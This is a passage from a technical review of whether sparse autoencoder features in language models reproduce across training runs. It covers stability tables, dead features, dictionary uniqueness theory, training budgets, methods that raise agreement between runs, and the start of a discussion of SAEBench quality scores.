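| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable features | Stable features |
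|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

With just over 60 features active per token, ReLU is much more stable than TopK but reconstructs the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. That trade-off can't fully explain the difference in stability, because the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 has more stable features than the TopK SAE with a $k$ of 32, even though their explained variance is nearly the same. However, that ReLU SAE uses almost three times as many active features per token.

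Dead features probably explain much of Song and colleagues' opposite result. A feature that is never active gets little or no training signal, so its direction stays close to random and has no real match in another run. PW-MCC averages over every feature, including the dead ones. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had more dead and rarely active features than their TopK SAEs, and that these pulled the average down. If half the features were dead and scored 0.15 (the chance level for an SAE of this size) and the other half averaged 0.8, the overall score would be about 0.47, which is what they measured. This is only an illustration, because they don't give the actual share of dead features.

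Their choice of settings may also have affected the scores, since they reported the setting with the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE. On Pythia-160M, the best ReLU setting was the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, so an even stronger one might have scored higher. Scores also varied by model. JumpReLU scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M, about the same as ReLU, but 0.74 on Gemma-2-2B, where ReLU scored 0.57.

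Song and colleagues also tested TopK and ReLU SAEs on synthetic data with 16 true features in eight dimensions. TopK recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, and ReLU with 0.63. But random directions are often similar in so few dimensions, and two random dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.6, so the ReLU SAE did little better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with ReLU's results on GPT-2, and may reflect this particular setup more than ReLU SAEs in general.

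The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of SAE types. Comparisons between them would be easier to interpret if they reported similarity both with and without dead features.

### Frequency is a weak guide to stability

Features that are active more often tend to be more reproducible. Song and colleagues grouped matched pairs of TopK features from Pythia-160M by how often they were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
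|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The large gap between 0.51 and 0.96 is between the top and bottom groups, which contain only 1% of the features. The other groups differ much less from each other, and similarity varies widely within each group. The figures in the table imply that the frequency group accounts for only about 6% of the variation in similarity between features.

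*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It used data from a single run to predict which features would be stable, and scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing would score 0.5. Frequency scored only 0.61 once features that were almost never active were excluded. A feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary scored 0.82, and six statistics together scored 0.87. Features in crowded parts of the dictionary returned more often than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected the reverse because they thought every run would be forced to find the isolated features.

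Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features appeared in all nine SAEs and the least frequent ones appeared in only one. But many features that appeared in only one SAE were active more often than the average feature that appeared in all nine, so frequent activation doesn't guarantee that a feature is reproducible.

### Interpretable features that only one run finds

Many features that fail to return still seem to be meaningful, which makes their absence matter more. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted which texts activated it. Features found in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but many found in only one SAE also scored well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with an average of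 0.72. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and a description about characters inside longer words.

This example shows that a single SAE can miss features that people would find meaningful, and that a feature with a clear description may not return. Paulo and Belrose chose it because it had a good description and a poor match, so we can't tell from it how common such cases are.

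Descriptions of stable and unstable features also differ in content. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature was active on words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one on "no longer" and similar expressions. In a test with 100 features, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. A feature that seems to detect a few letters is therefore a poor basis for a claim about the model. This pattern is only a tendency, and Paulo and Belrose's legal citation feature is an exception.

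### Why training doesn't settle on one dictionary

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the shape of the loss function, which has many local optima. A local optimum is a solution that small changes can't improve, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Runs that start from different weights can end at different local optima. Paulo and Belrose would have expected these solutions to share more features.

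*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how training can get stuck. Suppose there are two true features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is present at a time. The SAE has two units and can use one per input. In the ideal solution, each unit learns one feature. But suppose unit 1 is active for both features and unit 2 is dead. Unit 1's best output is then the average, (½, ½), whichever feature is present, which gives a squared error of ½ for each feature. A small move towards one feature lowers the error on that feature as much as it raises the error on the other, so the gradient is zero and training stops. Common training recipes include a step that revives dead units, which could get this SAE out of the bad solution. In a dictionary with thousands of features, there are many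 more ways for units to combine or divide concepts.

A low loss doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features either. Tang and colleagues constructed cases in which an SAE reconstructs its input almost perfectly, but none of its features match the true ones.

Another possible cause is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words starting with L might not activate on "lion" because a feature for that word does. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because it gets worse with longer training and with fewer active features, and both increased the overlap between their runs.

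*Aligned Training* (2026) proposes two further sources of instability. First, doubling a feature's encoder weights and halving its decoder vector leaves a ReLU SAE's reconstruction unchanged. This is unlikely to matter much here, because cosine similarity ignores length and many training recipes fix the length of decoder vectors. Second, the encoder and decoder learn separate directions, so different seeds can more easily lead to different solutions. Aligning the two directions made SAEs trained with different seeds more similar, for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B.

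### When is a dictionary unique?

Even with perfect training, different dictionaries might explain the data equally well. Whether that can happen depends partly on whether two different sets of active features can add up to the same activation vector. The relevant property is called the *spark* of the dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) defines it as

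$$\text{spark}(D) = \min\{\lVert z \rVert_0 : Dz = 0,\ z \neq 0\}$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $z$. Suppose two different combinations of at most $k$ features gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most $2k$ features that adds up to zero. If the spark is greater than $2k$, no such combination exists, so each vector has only one explanation with $k$ or fewer features. This is the spark condition.

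That determines which features are active when the dictionary is known, but an SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the dictionary can also be unique. Their theorem assumes that the data are combinations of at most $k$ directions from a dictionary that meets the spark condition. Given enough suitable samples, any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly with $k$ active features must match the original, apart from the order and scaling of its features.

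The number of samples needed for this guarantee is enormous. If the active features are chosen at random, the theorem guarantees a unique answer with probability $1 - \beta$ after

$$N = \frac{k+1}{\beta}\binom{F}{k}$$

samples, where $F$ is the number of features and $\binom{F}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of them. Song and colleagues' small synthetic test had 16 features with three active at a time, so a 95% guarantee takes about 45,000 samples. They used 50,000. For their SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features and $k$ = 20, the same formula gives about $10^{68}$ samples. They had 500 million. The formula gives a number that is sufficient, not one that is necessary, so the dictionary might be unique with far less data. The theorem just can't establish that it is.

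The theorem's other assumptions are also hard to meet in practice. It requires exact reconstruction, while Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs left about 11% of the variance unexplained. It assumes that the activations come from a sparse dictionary of known size, which nobody has shown for a language model. It also doesn't establish whether training will find a dictionary that fits the data perfectly. Song and colleagues accept that they can't verify all the conditions on real activations, and treat a high PW-MCC as empirical evidence of consistency, not as proof that the dictionary is unique.

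The spark condition can hold only if $k$ is at most half of $d$, the number of dimensions, because any $d + 1$ directions are linearly dependent and the spark therefore can't exceed $d + 1$. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so the largest possible $k$ is 256. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found almost no stable features at that setting. This may be a coincidence, since most of the features were dead, but there is little reason to expect an SAE so close to the limit to find a unique dictionary.

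Two SAEs with similar dictionaries can activate different features on the same input. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can do this and still reconstruct the data equally well. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had an average decoder similarity of 0.81, but of the matched features that were active on a token in at least one of two runs, only 40% were active in both. With $k$ = 40, about 23 of the 40 active features were the same. A study that records which features are active on a prompt could therefore get quite different results from two SAEs with similar dictionaries.

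### Too many features or too few

The theorem assumes that the learned dictionary is the same size as the true one. Song and colleagues used synthetic data to examine what happens when the sizes differ. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, the SAE recovered the true features well, at an average similarity of 0.95. Similarity between two runs was lower, at 0.77, because the SAE learned several near-copies of each true feature and the copies differed between runs. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, the SAE couldn't represent all the true features, and similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between runs.

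Both problems could occur in the same SAE. Language contains a few very common concepts and many rare ones. When Song and colleagues gave groups of true features similarly unequal frequencies, the SAE used a disproportionate share of its dictionary for the common groups. In one experiment, a group that occurred twice as often received about 2.5 times as many features. This leaves few features for the rare concepts, and different runs may learn different ones, which would help explain why rare features are less reproducible. It also suggests why a common feature might fail to return, since an SAE with more features than it needs for a common concept can divide that concept in several ways.

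### Several descriptions of the same region

Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so a dictionary with three features in one plane has a spark of at most 3 and fails the spark condition for every $k$ above 1. An SAE can then describe the plane equally well with different sets of directions. This happened in the synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, where only the features outside the shared plane returned almost every time.

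They found evidence in two tests that unstable features in GPT-2 also share a region. First, they took the unstable features from one SAE, found the main axes along which their decoder directions vary, and checked how well those axes described the unstable features of other SAEs. The axes described them almost as well as the other SAEs' own axes did. Second, they trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from one SAE's decoder directions, and it worked about equally well on another SAE.

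However, the shared region is large, spanning about 60% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features. Two SAEs could both have features in a 500-dimensional region without having learned the same concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic experiment shows only that this mechanism can produce unstable features, not that it produces all of them.

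Curved structures create a similar ambiguity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama 3.1 8B represents days, temperatures and colours along smooth curves or surfaces instead of giving each value an unrelated direction. An SAE can cover such a curve with several features, each active on one stretch. Nothing determines where one stretch ends and the next begins, so two runs could divide the same circle of weekdays at different points. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that some instability is natural and that researchers should look for groups of features that describe a curve together.

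*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether, as this account might imply, features in crowded regions appear to return only because another SAE has some direction nearby. The two features in such a match would often be active on different text. The activations of matched stable features had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or lower for the next-best match, and agreement was even higher in the most crowded parts of the dictionary. This is good evidence that the stable features are the same features in both SAEs. It doesn't settle what happens to the unstable features, which Gerasimov and colleagues are trying to explain.

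### Is there a correct set of features?

Paulo and Belrose take their results as evidence against a single correct set of features. They describe an SAE's features as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features that the model uses. They think there are many useful ways to divide the space into categories, and that each category can be divided further. They note that SAEs trained with different seeds seem to diverge as they get larger, so scaling up may not solve the problem.

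Song and colleagues respond that high consistency is achievable with a suitable type of SAE and settings. They argue that even if a dictionary is only a practical tool, it is more useful to science when its features are stable. An explanation of how several features work together is hard to check if the features change with every run. They accept that a single run is enough for initial exploration.

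These positions partly agree. Song and colleagues' average of 0.82 is compatible with many features failing to return, since 17% of their matched pairs had a similarity below 0.58. Paulo and Belrose found that some features returned in all nine of their SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the dictionary were arbitrary. The two groups disagree about whether better methods can make the remaining features return, or whether the model has no unique set of features to find.

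Agreement between runs doesn't by itself show that a feature represents the model correctly. SAEs with the same architecture and loss could all make the same mistake. For example, they could all learn a single feature for two concepts that usually occur together, and that feature would return in every run.

If Gerasimov and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues are right, some claims should be about a group of features or the region they span, rather than a single feature. One could test this by removing the region spanned by a small group of unstable features in one SAE, then doing the same with the corresponding group in another. If both removals changed the model's output in the same way, the group would be reproducible even though its individual features were not.

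## How do the training budget and the training method affect reproducibility?

The main comparisons in the previous section used SAEs trained on at least 500 million tokens. Many small studies use far fewer. For instance, most of the SAEs in *Aligned Training* were trained on 50 million. That is often enough for good reconstruction, but the features of separate runs keep becoming more similar long after reconstruction stops improving. Changing the training method can also increase agreement between runs, although some changes do so partly by leaving fewer features to compare.

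### A hundredth of the data

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used one layer each of Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and four types of SAE: ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK. The Matryoshka type orders its features so that the first part of the dictionary can reconstruct the input by itself. For the smaller budgets, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the language model's activations.

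Reconstruction was only slightly worse with a smaller training budget. It was measured by loss recovered, the share of the model's predictive ability that survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations (setting the activations to zero counts as 0%). For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 features and $k$ = 80, loss recovered was 97.9% after 5 million tokens and 98.7% after 500 million. Several other benchmark scores also changed little or showed no clear trend. However, the tests behind these comparisons are weak for BatchTopK. They pair SAEs with the same settings, and there were only four such pairs, so a p-value of 0.77 is poor evidence that two budgets perform equally well.

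The features themselves changed much more. In the table, "shared" features meet Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. "Counterpart agreement" requires only that the encoder and decoder matchings assign a feature the same partner in the reference SAE, no matter how dissimilar the two features are.

| Model | SAE type | Shared, 5M tokens | Shared, 25M | Shared, 50M | Counterpart agreement, 5M to 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
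| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% | 67% to 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% | 76% to 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% | 66% to 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% | 70% to 82% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% | 47% to 69% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% | 74% to 80% |

On Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens achieved almost all of the reference's reconstruction quality but recovered only 2% of its features. The shares of features recovered were still rising at 50 million tokens, especially for BatchTopK.

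The table doesn't show the highest overlap these figures could reach. Measuring that would require a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens with a different seed, because even two full runs learn many different features. If two such runs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, as Paulo and Belrose's much longer runs did, then 15% would be more than a third of the achievable overlap.

### Counterparts that have little in common

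Ghosh and colleagues conclude from the high counterpart agreement that small budgets produce recognisable versions of the reference features, which become more accurate with more data. One of their examples fits this description because both SAEs had a feature for comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than". Two other examples don't fit it. In one, a feature for medical topics in the small SAE corresponds to a feature for mathematical expressions and code in the reference, with an average similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. In the other, a feature for the word "average" corresponds to one for mathematical formatting, with a similarity below 0.2.

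Counterpart agreement can also be high for reasons unrelated to learning. Ghosh and colleagues followed the training configurations of SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. According to *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, SAEBench's default implementations start each decoder direction as a copy of the encoder direction. In two untrained SAEs of this kind, the encoder and decoder matchings are identical, so counterpart agreement would be 100%. After training, a high figure may partly reflect how closely each SAE's encoder still resembles its own decoder. In the ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens from Qwen3-8B, 70% of features had an agreed counterpart, but for more than half of those, the similarity of the encoders or the decoders was below 0.3. The strict rule is therefore the better guide to whether a feature has returned.

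### Did the SAEs start from the same weights?

The paper reports the batch size, widths and learning schedule but no seed. The SAEs very probably started from identical weights, because two of the three example pairs match features with the same number. The pair with the lowest similarity is feature 2782 in both the small SAE and the reference, and the "than" pair is feature 1507 in both. If the SAEs had started from different random weights, these numbers would be arbitrary, and on average only one feature in the entire dictionary would have a partner with its own number, so two matches in three examples would be extremely unlikely. The starting weights would be identical if the training code used one default seed for every run.

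A shared start is reasonable for isolating the effect of the budget, but it makes the SAEs more likely to agree. The table's figures are therefore probably higher than someone would get by training a small SAE with a new seed. This makes the low BatchTopK figures more striking, since 98% of features failed to match even with a shared start.

The ReLU figures are harder to interpret. A ReLU feature that was dead in both SAEs would have stayed roughly where it started, so it would count as a near-perfect match without learning anything. The distribution of similarities is consistent with this. On Qwen3-8B at 5 million tokens, 56% of the ReLU features that passed a threshold of 0.3 also passed 0.7, compared with 3% for BatchTopK. But ReLU features that really are stable would produce the same pattern, and Gerasimov and colleagues found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Counting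 only live features would help distinguish the two explanations.

The number of training steps is also unclear. Ghosh and colleagues write that they used the same number for every budget, but also that training uses each retained activation once, in batches of 2,048. These statements conflict, because at that batch size 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000.

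The sparsity results suggest that the small runs took more than 2,400 steps. The training recipe gradually increases the sparsity penalty over the first 5,000 steps, so a 2,400-step run would have reached only about half the intended penalty. On Gemma-2-2B, ReLU SAEs with 16,384 features had about 270 active features per token at a penalty of 0.03 and 84 at 0.06. The 5-million-token SAE with a penalty of 0.06 had 83, so it seems to have trained under the full penalty. Either it took many more steps, or Ghosh and colleagues shortened the warm-up to suit the smaller run.

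If the number of steps really was constant at that batch size, the small SAE was trained on each activation about 100 times, and the table shows the effect of less varied data. If the number of steps shrank with the data, the table shows the combined effect of less varied data and fewer steps. Koriagin and colleagues found that an SAE can reuse stored activations, but this doesn't settle which effect matters more, because their finding concerns reconstruction and interpretability, not agreement between runs. A researcher who cuts the budget to save GPU time will usually reduce both the data and the steps.

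### What more data can and can't fix

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it, as the amount of data grows, under four conditions:

- Both SAEs minimise the same objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the average loss on all possible data.
- Training gets close to the lowest achievable loss.
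- Every solution with the lowest loss has the same features, apart from their order.

More data directly helps only with the second condition. The third and fourth may not hold because training can settle in local optima and different dictionaries can explain the activations equally well, as discussed in the previous section.

The first condition can fail if researchers choose the data selectively. Ghosh and colleagues tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the chosen activation vectors were 29% longer than average. The resulting SAEs reconstructed ordinary activations less well than SAEs trained on random samples, but their features got better automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. Selective sampling slightly changes the training problem, so there is less reason to expect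 the features to match those of an SAE trained on random samples.

### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Liu's experiments show that training time affects reproducibility even when the data stay the same. The effect is clearest in the 128-dimensional model mentioned earlier, a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. SAE reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the data), but at that stage SAEs with different seeds had decoders no more similar than random dictionaries. For TopK SAEs, the average best-match similarity (MMCS) kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to a final value of 0.73. Stopping when the loss levelled off would have given these SAEs at most 2% of the training needed for their features to settle.

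Liu found the same gap on Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. On layer 21 of the largest model, the dictionaries ranged from 1.3 to 10 times the activations' effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions the activations fill. With enough training, all of them reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random-dictionary baseline, even those above the relative size where instability had seemed to begin. A small study that finds a wide SAE unstable may therefore just need to train it longer. Short training is unlikely to explain every difference between widths, because Paulo and Belrose still found less overlap in wider SAEs after 8 billion tokens.

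Agreement between runs can also rise temporarily. When Liu used resampling, which gives dead features new directions during training, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the level reached without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics, not to learned structure. A plausible explanation is that resampling often points dead features towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Two SAEs trained on the same data may reconstruct the same inputs badly, so their resampled features would briefly point the same way. A researcher who measured agreement only at epoch 10 would have wrongly concluded that this SAE was highly reproducible, whereas measurements at several points in training would have shown the drop.

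*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training raises decoder similarity first, while agreement in when the features are active and how they affect the model lags behind.

One reason for the delay may be that the loss provides little training signal for the features that contribute least to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features hardly affects reconstruction, so improving their directions can't lower the loss by much.

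More training also has diminishing returns. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off, going from 9.8% after 1 billion tokens to about 8% after 10 billion. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that stability at $k$ = 64 and 128 started low, rose steeply and then flattened. At $k$ = 256, it stayed close to zero all the way to 1 billion tokens, so longer training did not make up for a badly chosen setting.

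### Penalising large weights

A simple way to raise stability is to add a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss:

$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{enc} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{dec} \rVert^2\right)$$

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tested a weight penalty on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M with three seeds. The decoder directions had a fixed length, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. With the penalty, the share of live features that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%, and the average best-match similarity roughly doubled to about 0.7.

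However, about 90% of the features died. At $k$ = 40, 1,699 of the 16,384 features survived in one SAE, and 35% of those is about 600 shared features. The unpenalised SAE had up to 330 (2% of 16,384), so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage did. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn much the same ones, but they left that comparison to future work.

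The unpenalised SAEs also had unusually low average similarity, at most 0.32, when two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.18. By contrast, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found most features stable on the same model at $k$ = 64. The unpenalised SAEs may not have trained for long enough, which would make the penalty look more effective than it is.

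The penalty's effect also depends on other training choices, such as how the decoder is initialized. On images of handwritten digits, when the decoder started as a copy of the encoder, the penalty raised the share of live features that matched from about 2% to 22.5%. With the penalty but separate random starting weights for the encoder and decoder, the share was only 2.9%.

### Giving training less freedom

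*Aligned Training* aligns each feature's encoder direction $e_i$ with its decoder direction $d_i$. If an activation contains only feature $i$ with strength $s$, then $x = s\,d_i$. Ignoring the bias, the encoder computes $e_i \cdot x = s\,(e_i \cdot d_i)$, which equals $s$ only if $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$. In ordinary SAEs, $e_i \cdot d_i$ is close to 1 for many features but near zero for a substantial group. Features with higher values tend to have closer matches in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65).

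Aligned training makes the value exactly 1 for every feature. It learns an unrestricted vector $a_i$ and adds however much of the decoder direction is needed:

$$e_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\,d_i$$

In ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, aligned training cut the share of dead features from about 20% to almost none and improved reconstruction. The greater similarity between seeds mentioned in the previous section was present throughout training, though some of it may come from having fewer dead features. Unlike the weight penalty, aligned training raises agreement between seeds while leaving fewer features dead.

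Gerasimov and colleagues tested two other restrictions on GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to reconstruct its input at several levels of sparsity, so a feature has to be useful both in a small group and in a large one. At $k$ = 64, it raised the share of stable features from 52% to 72% and cut the share of unstable ones from 9.8% to 2.8%. Explained variance fell from 89.2% to 87.6%, which may be an acceptable loss for a study of individual features.

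The other method reweights errors in the loss. Squared error depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Dividing the error in each direction by its variance gives directions with less variance more influence, and could give rare features a stronger training signal. Moving towards this loss reduced the share of unstable features but also greatly reduced explained variance.

### Combining several runs

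A researcher can train several SAEs and keep the features that recur across them, instead of making each run more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of their SAEs one at a time, skipping any feature that had a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool. They then counted how many of the SAEs contained each pooled feature, used the 16,384 most common ones to initialize a new SAE, and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

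Features from as few as four SAEs were enough to build a dictionary dominated by features with high reappearance rates. The new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one, and its benchmark results were mixed. The average automated interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but scores fell on two tests of whether removing features has a targeted effect, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

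Pooling improves stability by selecting features that have already reappeared in other runs. It doesn't make the next ordinary run more likely to find a given feature. The brief final training partly undid the selection, because some features moved towards directions that reappear less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction. Longer training might therefore reduce the gain in stability further.

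Ensembling is a related approach that keeps the features from every SAE. Gadgil, Lin and Lee proposed two versions in 2025. One combines the dictionaries of SAEs trained from different initial weights, and the other trains SAEs in sequence, each on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. The combined dictionary can contain useful features that a single run would miss. But it also keeps features that only one run found, so an analyst who picks a feature from it still doesn't know whether another training run would find that feature.

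### Solving for the activations instead of predicting them

An ordinary SAE estimates all of its feature activations in a single step. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate these estimates are on synthetic data with 3,072 true features in 768 dimensions. A ReLU SAE found the true directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but the correlation between its activations and the true ones was only 0.83. When they kept the dictionary and solved for the best activations separately for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975. The encoder was therefore making avoidable errors, and during training such errors also distort the updates to the dictionary.

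Their method, ConSDL, therefore has no encoder. For each token, it looks for the non-negative activations $a$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_{dec}\,a - b_{dec} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The method computes the feature activations in 30 small steps. Each step adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, then subtracts a little from each and sets any negative ones to zero. The sparsity penalty makes the remaining activations too small, so the method re-estimates their sizes without it. It then updates the dictionary, with an extra penalty if two features active on the same token point in nearly the same direction.

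ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed. Choi and colleagues then trained it on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two vision models, with three seeds per setting. The average decoder similarity between runs was 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for six other types of SAE. The correlation between the activations of matched features was 0.78, compared with about 0.57.

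ConSDL's advantage over the best alternative is smaller, at 1.9% for decoder similarity and 13.3% for activation correlation. ConSDL therefore mainly makes matched features activate more consistently on the same inputs. This addresses the problem Nelson and colleagues found, in which SAEs with similar dictionaries used different features on the same token.

### What fits on one GPU

The weight penalty and aligned training add almost nothing to the cost of a run. HierarchicalTopK also needs only one SAE.

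ConSDL trains much more slowly than TopK but is still practical for a small model. Choi and colleagues measured 10.45 microseconds of training per token on an H100 for a dictionary of 12,288 features on Pythia-160M, compared with 1.05 for TopK. Training on 500 million tokens would take about 87 minutes instead of nine, plus the time needed to run the language model. Analysis takes 8.2 microseconds per token instead of 0.4, which hardly matters for a few thousand prompts. Choi and colleagues haven't shown that the gains hold for models with billions of parameters or for much larger dictionaries.

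Pooling and ensembling multiply the training compute by the number of SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that training on an H100 takes eight to ten hours per billion tokens. At that speed, training four SAEs one after another on a billion tokens each would take 32 to 40 hours, and ten would take 80 to 100. Training them together would take less time. A researcher who has already trained SAEs with several seeds to measure stability can build a pooled SAE with little more compute than the final 2 million training tokens require.

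### Does more agreement mean better features?

Agreement between runs doesn't by itself show that a method is better, because it is easy to produce artificially. A training method that ignored the data and always returned the same dictionary would agree perfectly across runs. Some real methods raise a milder version of this concern. Archetypal SAEs build every decoder direction from representative points in the data, which is meant to make runs more alike. *Aligned Training* attributes their reported stability to starting every run from the same representative points. Another method trains two SAEs side by side and penalises them for learning different features, so their agreement on a feature isn't independent evidence for it.

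Choi and colleagues' own experiments include a case where the less useful dictionary had the higher agreement. They tested ConSDL with and without the penalty on similar directions, using dictionaries of 12,288 features:

| Model | Penalty on similar directions | Decoder similarity between runs | Duplicate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | No | 0.84 | 3,191 |
| Pythia-160M | Yes | 0.81 | 0 |
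| CLIP (vision) | No | 0.85 | 5,564 |
| CLIP (vision) | Yes | 0.78 | 1 |

In SAEs trained without the penalty, up to 45% of the dictionary consisted of near-copies. Near-copies can raise agreement between runs because each one has several possible matches in the other run. When Choi and colleagues removed them, the agreement of these SAEs fell.

Across the synthetic experiments, agreement among runs correlated strongly with recovery of the true features (0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for activations). But these correlations combine easy and difficult settings, and every method does well on both measures when the problem is easy, so they don't show that adding a constraint to raise agreement will also improve recovery. They do support treating low agreement as a warning sign, since a method whose runs disagree can't have found the true features every time.

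A more convincing improvement would raise agreement without reducing the number of distinct live features or the quality of reconstruction. ConSDL does this on small models and aligned training looks promising, but the weight penalty falls short. Even when a method meets this standard, its features aren't necessarily more useful. On 113 text classification tasks, classifiers using only the best one or five ConSDL features did about as well as those using ordinary SAE features.

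Two methods can also each find the same features with every new seed but divide the same concept into different numbers of features. On Pythia-160M, Choi and colleagues found a ReLU feature for baseball that corresponded to several ConSDL features, including ones for team names, pitching and field positions, which were mostly active on different tokens.

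## Do standard quality scores show that features are meaningful?

Most studies judge an SAE with quality scores that require only one training run. The best of these scores change little when someone repeats the test. However, SAEs with partly random weights can score almost as well as fully trained ones, and so can SAEs trained on language models that have learned nothing. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a particular feature reflects something the language model learned.

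### What the scores measure

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight tests of SAE quality. Five of them go beyond reconstruction and appear often in later studies:

- Sparse probing looks for the features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive and negative reviews. It then trains a simple classifier on the best *k* features alone, often just one, and reports its accuracy.
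- Automated interpretability has a language model predict which new texts activate a feature, using only a description that a language model wrote. The score is the share of correct predictions, usually averaged over 1,000 randomly chosen features.
- RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages the success of the intended change (cause) and the absence of side effects (isolation).
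- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies on the wrong cue, such as gender when it should predict profession. It removes the *N* features most associated with that cue and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. It removes the *N* features that matter most to one classifier, and subtracts the average damage to the others from the damage to that one.

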